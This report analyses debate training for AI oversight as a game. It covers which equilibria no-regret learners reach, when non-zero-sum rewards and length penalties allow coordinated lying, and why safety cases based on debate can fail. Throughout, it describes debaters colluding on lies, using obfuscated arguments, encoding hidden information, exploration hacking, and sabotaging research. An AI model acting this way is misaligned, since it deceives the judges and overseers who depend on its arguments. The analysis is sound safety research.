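# What no-regret training guarantees in general-sum oversight games with a learned judge

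## Debate training as a game with a judge

Debate is a proposed method of training AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Two models argue over the answer, a judge that may know far less than either of them decides which argued better, and the verdict is the reward used to train both models. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too hard for a person to check directly.

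The protocol is short:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

Each debater learns to maximise its own chance of winning, so whatever one gains the other loses. Training uses self-play, in which a single model argues both sides over many debates and an optimiser makes winning statements more likely. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer and skip the debate.

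Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears this one line of argument and nothing about beaches or the weather in Alaska. The full reason for the right answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but a single path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches one game of Go between professionals learns something about which of them is stronger.

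### Why honesty should win

The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep the lie consistent with every surrounding fact, while the opponent only has to find one flaw. Irving and colleagues support this claim with an analogy from complexity theory, in which the judge is a fast algorithm instead of a human and the debaters have unlimited computing power. By checking a single model's answer, such a judge can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If it watches a debate under optimal play instead, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which contains all problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

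In a debate over how many primes there are below some huge number, Alice states a total. If it is false, her count for at least one half of the range must be false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits that half again and Bob points again, until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge can test that, so Alice's best strategy is to give the true count at the start.

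Both debaters may defend the same answer, unlike opposing lawyers in a courtroom, and neither is assigned to deceive the judge. Because their payoffs are opposed, each debater gains by exposing the other's lies and has nothing to gain from a truce. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly but thought this would make things worse, because without an independent definition of honesty, the two could collude on lies that sound consistent.

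"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with handwritten digits. The debaters saw the image, but the judge, a small image classifier, did not. One debater claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, six in all. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, while the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. The lies that still worked clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. The debaters were not trained. A search program with full access to the judge chose the pixels, which approximates optimal play, so the experiment does not show whether training would find that play.

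Whether lying is harder depends on the problem and the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can get around the prime-counting logic with an obfuscated argument. For example, a quick test can show both debaters that the product of two large primes is composite, but no known method finds its factors in reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater can call the number prime, divide the range of possible factors into intervals, and claim that each interval contains none. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which.

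Human judges can also favor a debater for reasons other than truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports a test in which 196 of the judges' written responses came from debates where one side used an argument built on a cognitive bias. In 121 of those responses (62%), the judge sided with that debater. Such an argument need not be false, so the result doesn't directly measure how well lies do.

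### The game in a table

Suppose a judge picks the honest debater seven times in ten when only one of the two is honest, and otherwise picks each debater half the time. These numbers are invented. Each cell gives Alice's chance of winning, then Bob's.

| | Bob honest | Bob dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice honest** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| **Alice dishonest** | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A strategy is a complete plan of play, here either "honest" or "dishonest", and a payoff is what a player earns given both players' strategies. A mixed strategy chooses among strategies at random with set probabilities, such as arguing honestly with probability 3/4. The two payoffs add up to 1 in every cell, so this is a constant-sum game. Most authors call it zero-sum, since subtracting a constant from everyone's payoff doesn't change anyone's incentives. In a general-sum game the total varies from cell to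 cell, so some outcomes can be better for both players than others.

Alice earns 0.2 more by arguing honestly, whatever Bob does, and this difference is called the honest edge. She earns 0.5 instead of 0.3 against an honest Bob, and 0.7 instead of 0.5 against a dishonest one. A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy does better whatever the opponents do. Here, dishonesty is strictly dominated for both debaters.

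A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen strategies, one per player, where no player could earn more by changing only their own. It gives no probability to a strictly dominated strategy, because the player could earn more by moving that probability to the strategy that dominates it. So the only Nash equilibrium in the table is for both debaters to be honest.

A constant sum does not by itself favor honesty. If the judge leans the other way, so that the liar wins seven times in ten, the payoffs still add up to 1 but honesty becomes the dominated strategy. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes the general task as finding incentives that direct strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) gives a model in which competition leads to an undesirable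 equilibrium. Two debaters commit to answers in turn, each earns most when the human picks its answer, and evidence for the truth persuades slightly less than evidence for the falsehood. If the first debater tells the truth, the second wins outright by contradicting it. If the first gives the false answer, the second agrees and shares the win, because it would lose by contradicting it. The first debater can foresee both replies, so it gives the false answer, and the human never hears the true one even though both debaters slightly prefer the human to be right.

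### Policies, reference models and KL penalties

A language model has a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. This policy determines how the model argues in every debate, so in debate training a strategy is a whole policy and an equilibrium is a pair of policies.

Training usually starts from a model that already writes competently, and developers often keep a frozen copy of it as a reference model. The KL penalty is a charge for moving away from that copy. In the form given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training maximises the average over prompts x of

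E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ),

where π is the policy, ρ the reference model, y a response drawn from π, r the reward, and β a number that sets the size of the charge. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model considers unlikely. If the reference model argues honestly half the time and the policy nine times in ten, and those are the only two options, the divergence is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37. With β at 0.1, that costs the policy 0.037 of reward.

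The textbook's reason for the penalty is that a policy trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit errors in that reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty because it stabilises long training runs, while *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several projects that got better results without it.

### Frozen and trained judges

A human cannot read millions of debates, so Irving and colleagues expected a model that predicts human verdicts to judge most of them. Such a learned judge can be frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change while the debaters train, as in the experiments of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). It can also be trained, meaning that it is updated alongside the debaters. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has an example from a related kind of game, where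 the model that scores arguments and the models it scores train in alternating rounds.

The payoffs stay fixed when the judge is frozen, but training the judge changes them during the game's training and in effect makes the judge a third player with its own reward. Irving and colleagues deliberately froze the judge in the digit experiment because training it together with the debaters would have required the true labels during the game, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has them.

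### What counts as a dishonest outcome

Theorists of debate mostly define success by whether the answer is correct. For Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a protocol succeeds if, in every equilibrium of its game, the answering debater is correct on almost all questions. This report focuses instead on the debaters' conduct, so an outcome is dishonest if a debater asserts something it could know to be false, whatever the verdict.

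"Could know" means could know with the information and computing power the debater has. A sincere mistake about something the debater could not have found out doesn't count. The obfuscated argument about the composite number counts because the debater claims the number is prime when it could easily find out that it isn't, even though it cannot tell which interval contains a factor.

Leaving out the verdict matters because a judge can reach the right answer from false arguments, as when both debaters lie and the less convincing liar is defending the wrong answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a correct verdict only loosely constrains the debate behind it. In the paper's model, a debater can slightly alter its probability estimates to pass on information about an unrelated matter without reducing its chance of winning.

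### Existence, uniqueness and training

"Does debate make models honest?" combines three questions that have different kinds of answer. One is whether an honest equilibrium exists. Much of the theory has addressed this question and how much computation honesty requires. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, argues that the honest debater in the 2018 protocol might have to simulate an exponential number of computing steps, and presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

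A debate game with an honest equilibrium can also have dishonest ones. Suppose both debaters in the table also collect a bonus whenever their statements agree, whether they tell the truth or the same lie. A bonus of 0.1 makes the game general-sum but leaves dishonesty strictly dominated. With a bonus of 0.3, two liars earn 0.8 each, and either would drop to 0.7 by switching to honesty while the other kept lying. Joint lying is then a Nash equilibrium, as is joint honesty. The strongest way to exclude such outcomes is to make honesty the best strategy against any opponent, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) achieves for its protocol on each individual question. The earlier prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may depend on the strategy in complicated ways.

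In the game with the 0.3 bonus, honesty has the higher expected reward when the opponent is honest more than one time in six, and lying does when the opponent is honest less often than that. Two learners that drift toward whichever strategy currently earns more will therefore end up honest or dishonest depending on where they started, which can't be predicted from a list of equilibria alone. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would settle near honest equilibria, but they knew of no theory that said it would. They also described how it could fail if both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose to one that starts lying again. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that a winning honest strategy may exist without any learner being able to find it. The paper constructs cases where opposed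 debaters cannot learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters can learn them with only a constant number of mistakes.

In the long run, a no-regret learning rule does as well on average as the best single fixed strategy would have done. When two such learners play a zero-sum game, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In a general-sum game, it approaches only the wider set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which the players' choices can be coordinated. If the players are jointly dishonest in some of these equilibria, then proving that every Nash equilibrium is honest does not show that the trained models will be honest.

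### What a safety argument needs

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how much can hang on this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The argument has four claims:

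1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium the agent errs in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting far.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Buhl and colleagues divide the claim about training into three parts. First, efficient models that play the equilibrium must exist, which they would support with a proof. Second, training must have converged to a local equilibrium, which they would check by looking for diminishing returns and roughly sensible outputs. Third, that local equilibrium must be an approximate global one. They call their evidence for this third part weak. The evidence is that fast algorithms exist for a related type of game when the whole game can be written out as a table, which nobody can do for debates between language models. Their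 main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. They do not yet know how to rule it out.

In a general-sum game, debate training can pass a test for equilibrium without reaching one that the error bound covers, and better exploration would not fix this. Buhl and colleagues count an equilibrium as reached when neither debater can improve its expected payoff by changing its policy. A coarse correlated equilibrium also passes this test on average over a training run, because neither debater would have gained by switching to one fixed policy throughout. Reward curves can be flat in both cases. But the error bound covers only equilibria in which each debater's policy is chosen independently, so it would not apply to a run that had settled into coordinated lying. Continued training in deployment would not obviously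 help, because it uses the same reward that led the debaters there.

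## Regret and the equilibria it leads to

A debater's regret is how much more it could have earned over a training run if it had argued differently and its opponent's arguments had stayed the same. The amount depends on which changes to the debater's arguments we allow, and different choices lead to different kinds of equilibrium.

### External regret and swap regret

Suppose Alice plays strategy aₜ in round t, Bob plays bₜ, and Alice earns u(aₜ, bₜ). Over T rounds, her average external regret is

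max over k of (1/T) Σₜ [u(k, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where k runs over all her strategies. This is what she would have gained per round by playing the best single strategy throughout. Her average swap regret is

max over φ of (1/T) Σₜ [u(φ(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where φ is a rule that gives each strategy a replacement, which may be the strategy itself. One such rule replaces every strategy with k, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

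For example, say Alice decides before each debate whether to cite a real figure, cite an invented one, or argue without figures. Bob decides whether to challenge her logic or her figures. The table uses made-up numbers to show Alice's chance of winning with each argument against the challenge Bob chose.

| Round | Bob challenges | Real figure | Invented figure | No figures | Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
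| 1 | logic | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | invented, 0.5 |
| 2 | figures | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | none, 0.6 |
| 3 | logic | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | invented, 0.5 |
| 4 | figures | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | none, 0.6 |
| 5 | logic | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | invented, 0.5 |
| Total | | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Alice earned 2.7. Citing the real figure in every round would also have earned 2.7, and the other two fixed strategies would have earned less, so her external regret is 0. But in rounds 1, 3 and 5, when she cited the invented figure, the real one would have earned 0.7 instead of 0.5 each time. That replacement gains 0.6 in total, and no replacement improves rounds 2 and 4, so her average swap regret is 0.6 / 5 = 0.12.

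The invented figure is strictly dominated, since it does 0.2 worse than the real one against either challenge. Alice still uses it in three out of five rounds with no external regret, because she drops figures exactly when Bob attacks them, which no fixed strategy can do. An example like this needs at least three strategies, because with only two, replacing one wherever it occurs is the same as playing the other throughout. Zero external regret then implies zero swap regret.

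*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen et al., 2023) uses a third measure, internal regret, which lets a player replace only one of its strategies. Low internal regret alone guarantees little in a debate. If Alice picks at random among N possible texts, she uses each in about one round in N, so replacing a single text gains almost nothing however badly she argues. Chen and colleagues therefore look for algorithms that keep both internal and external regret low.

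A common objection to all these measures is that if Alice had argued differently, Bob would have too. Perchet (2018), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, replies that without knowing how the opponent would have reacted, the actual record is the best available basis for comparison. The objection has some force in debate training, because Bob is a model that adapts to Alice. Low regret means only that no fixed strategy would have done much better for Alice against what Bob actually did, which is enough for the link to equilibrium but does not show that a different training run would have gone worse for her.

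### From regret to equilibrium

Let μ be the empirical distribution of play, meaning the share of rounds in which Alice and Bob played each pair of strategies. It is a joint distribution, so it records which of Alice's strategies went with which of Bob's. If the debaters randomize within each round, μ also averages over those random choices.

Suppose a mediator draws a pair of strategies from μ and privately tells each player its part. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), no player gains by committing to a fixed strategy before hearing its part, as long as the other follows the mediator. In a correlated equilibrium (CE), no player gains by deviating even after hearing its part. An ε-CCE or ε-CE allows average gains of up to ε.

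If every player's average external regret is at most ε, then μ is an ε-CCE. For Alice and any fixed strategy k, the proof takes three lines:

1. Her gain from committing to k is E_μ[u(k, b)] − E_μ[u(a, b)], which equals (1/T) Σₜ [u(k, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)], because averaging over μ is the same as averaging over rounds.
2. This is at most her average external regret, which is the largest such gain over all k.
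3. Her regret is at most ε, so her gain is too.

The same argument applies to Bob. If we replace k with φ(a) and external regret with swap regret, it proves that μ is an ε-CE. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) credits the original result for correlated equilibria to Hart and Mas-Colell, who proved it in 2000 using internal regret.

The proof doesn't depend on how the players' payoffs are related, so the result holds in general-sum games with any number of players. However, it only guarantees that average play approaches the set of CCEs. In *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) point out that average play can do this without settling on any one CCE, and that the set is typically large.

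Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, because the players choose independently and so a player learns nothing new about the other's part from hearing its own. Every CE is also a CCE, because committing to k is one of the deviations that a CE rules out.

In general, each set is strictly larger than the one inside it. In the earlier game, both debaters collect a bonus of 0.3 whenever their statements agree. If a coin toss tells both to be honest or both to lie, each earns 0.8 by following it. Deviating would earn 0.3 when the other is honest and 0.7 when the other lies. The coin toss is therefore a CE, but it is not a Nash equilibrium because the debaters' choices are correlated. The five rounds in the table give a CCE that is not a CE if Bob earns the same whatever either player does. Neither player then has any external regret, but Alice would still gain by replacing the invented figure.

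### The zero-sum theorem

In a two-player zero-sum game, the marginals of any CCE μ form a Nash equilibrium, even though the set of CCEs is larger than the set of Nash equilibria. Alice's marginal x is how often she plays each strategy under μ, ignoring what Bob does, and y is Bob's marginal. MacQueen (2023) proves this in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, and also proves that the marginals of an ε-CCE form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone.

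The proof has four steps. Let w be Bob's payoff, with u + w = c in every outcome, and let v and v′ be Alice's and Bob's average payoffs under μ.

1. Alice gains at most ε by committing to any strategy k, so u(k, y) ≤ v + ε. Only Bob's marginal matters here because k is fixed.
2. Bob gains at most ε by committing to any strategy j, so w(x, j) ≤ v′ + ε.
3. This step uses the constant sum. Since w = c − u and v′ = c − v, step 2 becomes u(x, j) ≥ v − ε.
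4. Averaging step 3 over Bob's marginal gives u(x, y) ≥ v − ε. Together with step 1, this gives u(k, y) ≤ u(x, y) + 2ε, so Alice gains at most 2ε by switching to k. Exchanging the players' roles gives the same for Bob.

When the payoffs have a constant sum, Alice earns whatever Bob does not, so Bob's lack of a good deviation puts a lower limit on what she earns. This step can fail when the sum is not constant. In the bonus game, for example, debaters who follow the coin toss are each honest half the time and each earn 0.8. If they instead chose independently, with each still honest half the time, they would often disagree and earn only 0.65 each on average. Either could then earn 0.75 by always being honest, so the marginals are not a Nash equilibrium.

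If Bob earns one minus Alice's payoff, as in ordinary debate, his total over the five rounds in the table is 2.3. He would have earned 3.5 by challenging her figures every time, so his average external regret is 0.24. Alice can keep using the invented figure without regret only if Bob keeps playing badly, which a no-regret learner would not do for long.

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also use an exact form of the zero-sum result. The duality gap is the total the two players could gain if each switched to its best reply to the other's marginal. In a two-player zero-sum game, this gap equals the sum of the players' external regrets, which is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 in the example.

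Low regret limits how often debaters argue dishonestly. Suppose the honest edge is at least δ whatever the opponent does. A debater who argues dishonestly with probability p could gain at least δp by replacing each dishonest argument with its honest counterpart. The two debaters' gains add up to at most the duality gap, so if each has regret of at most ε, the average of their dishonesty rates is at most ε/δ. With an honest edge of 0.2 and regret of 0.01, the limit is 5%.

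The theorem covers debates with several turns, because a strategy here is a complete plan for the debate. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) proves the same 2ε result for two-player zero-sum Markov games, where each move also affects which situation the players face next.

### From regret to wrong answers

Lechner and colleagues prove a related result that counts wrong answers directly. In their model, a Proposer gives a yes-or-no answer and defends it, a Responder argues against it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. The Proposer loses the round if the judge rejects the answer, and the Responder loses if the judge accepts it. The debaters do not know the judge's exact rule at the start and have to learn from its verdicts, which in the basic model are free of errors. Over any number of rounds,

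wrong answers ≤ Proposer's regret + Responder's regret,

where both regrets are totals instead of averages.

The Proposer's regret is its number of losses, because a Proposer who knew the judge's rule would never lose. The Responder cannot win every round, because sometimes the Proposer gives the right answer with arguments that no reply can defeat. Lechner and colleagues call such rounds irrefutable and define the Responder's regret as its losses minus the number of irrefutable rounds. Both regrets compare a player's losses with the fewest it could have had, whereas external regret compares them with the losses of its best single strategy over the whole record. A Responder limited to a few stock replies could have no external regret relative to those replies and still lose many rounds that a better reply would have won.

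In the proof, let T be the number of rounds and U the number of irrefutable ones. No irrefutable round has a wrong answer, so there are at most T − U wrong answers. Exactly one debater loses each round, so the two debaters' losses add up to T. The number of wrong answers is therefore at most the Proposer's losses plus the Responder's losses minus U. This equals the sum of the two regrets.

Requiring exactly one loser per round serves the same purpose as the constant sum in the zero-sum theorem. If both debaters could avoid a loss in some rounds, we would have to add those rounds to the bound, because every one of them could contain a wrong answer.

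An example from the same paper shows why the Responder should minimise regret instead of losses. The same question comes up every round, and the Proposer can defend either answer with a sound or an unsound argument, without knowing which is which. If the argument is unsound, the judge rules however the Responder tells it to. A Responder that agrees with the Proposer will let a wrong answer stand. With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with a wrong answer and an unsound argument, and it never changes them because it never loses. On average, at least a quarter of all answers are wrong, even though the Proposer's expected number of losses over the entire run is at most 1.5.

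Every Responder loses all its rounds against a perfect Proposer, so the agreeable Responder's worst-case losses are no worse than any other's. But it has high regret when the Proposer keeps using an unsound argument, because it could have won those rounds by disagreeing. If the Responder always disagrees, the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5.

The bound is useful only if the debaters can achieve low regret. In the earlier case where opposed debaters fail to learn, the Responder has no regret, but the Proposer's regret can reach half the number of rounds. In the worst case, half the answers are wrong. The result also doesn't cover lies told in support of a right answer, which count as dishonest in this report but not as mistakes in the paper's model.

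### Which policy the guarantee covers

The guarantee that no-regret learning leads to a CCE applies to μ, the joint play averaged over training. Sampling from μ means picking a training step at random and taking both debaters from that step. If both debaters were honest in the first half of training and lied in the second half, the sampled debaters are always either both honest or both lying.

Sampling each debater's policy from an independently chosen random training step gives the marginals, or separately averaged policies. The zero-sum theorem covers these policies, but in a general-sum game they may not be close to any equilibrium, as the coin toss in the bonus game showed.

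Averaging policies means averaging the probabilities they give to responses. A developer can do this by saving copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and choosing one at random for each debate. Averaging the networks' parameters is a different operation, and the theorem does not cover the resulting model.

Developers who deploy the last checkpoint get no guarantee from these results, even in a zero-sum game. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) studies optimistic multiplicative weights update, a widely used no-regret algorithm, in zero-sum games with two strategies per player. In one family of these games, the payoff table contains a number δ that can be arbitrarily small. Earlier work had shown that the learners can be far from equilibrium after roughly 1/δ rounds or more. Cai and colleagues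 show that they stay far from it for about 1/δ more rounds, long enough that a randomly chosen checkpoint may well come from this period. For some games, the duality gap of individual checkpoints, averaged over the run, is still above ε after a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε.

A single checkpoint can have a large duality gap even when the guarantee for a random training step holds. The guarantee compares following μ with committing to one strategy before the step is drawn, whereas the duality gap lets each player tailor a reply to that checkpoint. For example, two learners can cycle through strategies so that one of them is exploitable at every step, while their average play is close to equilibrium.

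Other results are more encouraging. Cai and colleagues prove that in two-strategy games whose equilibrium mixes both strategies, at least one checkpoint of the same algorithm gets close to equilibrium, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/6). With another algorithm, optimistic gradient descent ascent, the last checkpoint approaches equilibrium at a rate of T^(−1/2). The difficult games also have equilibria that mix both strategies, unlike a game in which honesty dominates. Whether dominance makes the last checkpoint safe depends on the learning algorithm.

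The difference matters for the safety case of Buhl and colleagues because their equilibrium is a property of the debaters' current weights. Low regret over the whole run does not establish that the final weights are at such an equilibrium. It also does not rule out the instability that Irving and colleagues worried about, in which honest debaters forget how to answer lies. A run could pass through such a phase, or end in one, and still have low average regret.

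### How many rounds it takes

The simplest learning rule, follow the leader, always plays the option that has earned the most so far, and it can fail badly. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which two options take turns doing well, so the current leader always does badly in the next round. The rule loses almost every round, while sticking with either option would have lost only half, so the average regret is about 1/2.

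Hedge avoids this by choosing at random. It plays each strategy with probability proportional to exp(η × the strategy's total payoff so far), where η is the learning rate. With N strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1, the total regret after T rounds is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large because Hedge shifts weight to good strategies slowly, and a large η makes the second term large because recent rounds change the weights too much. The best choice is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives an average regret of at most √(ln N / (2T)). According to de Rooij and colleagues, this bound matches the known worst-case lower bound.

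Chen and colleagues model the number of possible texts in a debate as N = 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the response and can be in the hundreds or thousands. If N = 2^1000, then ln N is about 693, and reaching an average regret of 0.01 takes 693 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 3.5 million rounds. Doubling the number of texts adds only about 3,500 rounds, but halving the regret quadruples the total.

This figure is for choosing a single text, but a policy has to choose one for every question. With 1,000 questions there are N^1000 possible policies, and the same formula gives about 3.5 billion rounds. Hedge would also have to track a separate payoff for every text, which is impossible at this scale, so practical methods need a way to search for good replies that takes less computation.

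Low swap regret, which would guarantee a CE, is much harder to reach. Buzaglo and colleagues give the classical bound on average swap regret as about √(N ln N / T), so the number of rounds has to exceed the number of possible texts. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) gives an algorithm that needs only a power of ln N rounds for any fixed level of regret. But the number of rounds grows exponentially as the permitted regret shrinks, and Peng and Rubinstein prove that this is unavoidable in general. Buzaglo and colleagues list the rate of a similar algorithm as log log N / log T. At that rate, ignoring constant factors, reaching a swap regret of 0.01 with 2^1000 texts would take about 10^284 rounds.

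## Which rewards take debate out of the zero-sum case

The zero-sum theorem requires payoffs that add up to a constant, and many practical reward schemes don't meet this condition. A penalty for long answers, for example, makes the total depend on how much both debaters write. This penalty is harmless when the debaters speak at the same time, but not when they take turns.

### The competitive part and the shared part

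Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that every two-player game splits in exactly one way into a zero-sum game and a game in which both players earn the same. If Alice earns u₁ and Bob earns u₂, the split is

u₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/2 + (u₁ + u₂)/2

u₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/2 + (u₁ + u₂)/2.

In each line, the first term is the competitive part and the second is the shared part. In a constant-sum game, the shared part is the same in every outcome.

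The earlier game with a bonus of 0.3 for agreement splits like this:

| Alice, Bob | Competitive part for Alice | Shared part for each |
|---|---|---|
| honest, honest | 0 | 0.8 |
| honest, dishonest | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| dishonest, honest | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| dishonest, dishonest | 0 | 0.8 |

Honesty adds 0.2 more than lying to the competitive part of the reward whatever Bob does, while doing the same as Bob adds 0.3 more to the shared part than doing the opposite. So when Bob lies, lying yields 0.1 more in total than honesty.

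Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what each player should receive when players can sign binding agreements and pay each other. If the shared part varies, debaters could gain by coordinating, but they may not manage to, because they can neither sign such agreements nor pay each other.

*Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) shows that when players learn with Hedge, the competitive part of the game pushes apart runs with slightly different starting points, while the shared part counteracts this. The paper calls Hedge by another name, multiplicative weights update. Removing the shared part brings back the theorem about average play, but it doesn't make individual checkpoints any steadier.

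### When a varying total is harmless

Suppose Alice and Bob each submit one statement without seeing the other's, and each pays a charge c per word. Let p(a, b) be Alice's chance of winning with statement a against Bob's statement b, and let ℓ be a statement's length in words. Then

u₁(a, b) = p(a, b) − c·ℓ(a)

u₂(a, b) = 1 − p(a, b) − c·ℓ(b).

The total is 1 − c·ℓ(a) − c·ℓ(b), which varies. Three steps show that the game is still equivalent to a constant-sum one:

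1. Imagine paying each debater whatever the other is charged. Alice now earns v₁ = u₁ + c·ℓ(b), and Bob earns v₂ = u₂ + c·ℓ(a).
2. These payments cancel the charges in the total, so v₁ + v₂ = 1.
3. Regret compares what Alice would earn from two different statements against the same statement by Bob. The payment c·ℓ(b) is the same in both cases, so v₁(k, b) − v₁(a, b) = u₁(k, b) − u₁(a, b). The same holds for Bob.

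External and swap regrets are therefore the same in both games, as are the sets of Nash equilibria, CEs and CCEs. The marginals of any CCE in the game with length charges form a Nash equilibrium. The developer never has to make the payments, which are used only in the proof.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games*, call such games zero-sum equivalent. A two-player game belongs to this class exactly when the total payoff is a function of Alice's strategy plus a function of Bob's. One of their examples, a contest in which two players spend their own resources to win a prize, has the same structure as a debate with length charges. A game with two strategies per player is zero-sum equivalent exactly when the total payoffs on the two diagonals of its table have the same sum. The game with the 0.3 bonus fails this test because its diagonals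 sum to 3.2 and 2.0.

A game can pass this test even though both players would prefer a different outcome. Suppose a long statement raises a debater's chance of winning against a short one by 0.15, and costs 0.1 more:

| | Bob short | Bob long |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice short** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.35, 0.55 |
| **Alice long** | 0.55, 0.35 | 0.4, 0.4 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma because both debaters would earn more if they both wrote short statements, but each does better with a long one whatever the other does. Its diagonals both sum to 1.8, so it is zero-sum equivalent, and no-regret learners will end up writing long statements almost all the time. No equilibrium of any of the three kinds contains a pact to keep statements short.

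Equivalence to a zero-sum game doesn't guarantee honesty, and neither does a constant sum. If an honest argument needs 250 more words than a lie and each word reduces the reward by 0.001, honesty's advantage of 0.2 becomes a disadvantage of 0.05, and the learners approach a dishonest Nash equilibrium. A KL penalty also applies to a debater's own policy, but it needs separate treatment.

### Why the proof fails when debaters take turns

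Now suppose Alice speaks first and Bob replies. Bob's strategy specifies a reply to every possible opening, so the number of words he writes depends on Alice's opening as well as on his strategy. The imagined payment to Alice in step 1 therefore changes when she changes her opening, so it no longer cancels in step 3.

For example, say Alice can open with one of two answers. Refuting answer 1 takes 200 words and refuting answer 2 takes 100, again at 0.001 per word. The judge accepts either answer with probability 0.6 if Bob concedes, which costs him nothing, and with probability 0.45 if he refutes it. Alice wins if the judge accepts. Leaving out Alice's own charge, which we can take to be the same for both answers, the payoffs are:

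| | Bob refutes | Bob concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice gives answer 1** | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| **Alice gives answer 2** | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.6, 0.4 |

If Alice gives answer 1, both debaters get more reward when Bob concedes. Bob's best plan is to concede answer 1 and refute answer 2, so Alice does best by giving answer 1, which is harder to refute. If Alice could know that answer 1 is false, the length penalty has let her lie go unchallenged. If Bob could know it too and concedes by saying that he agrees, both debaters are dishonest.

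The diagonals sum to 1.8 and 1.9, so this game is not zero-sum equivalent. Making the two refutations equally long would not change this, because Bob could still plan to refute one answer and concede the other, and Alice's opening would still determine whether he is penalized. The proof works if Bob's penalty is the same whatever he says, as with a fixed penalty per turn.

Dropping length penalties altogether can let a debater win by writing more. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic with no word limit won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer text.

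A developer could keep the charge and restore the constant sum by paying Alice whatever Bob is charged. She would then earn 0.65 if Bob refuted answer 1, more than the 0.6 she gets when he concedes, so the two would no longer both prefer a concession. But Bob would still concede, and Alice would still prefer answer 1. She would also have a new reason to make claims that take a long time to refute.

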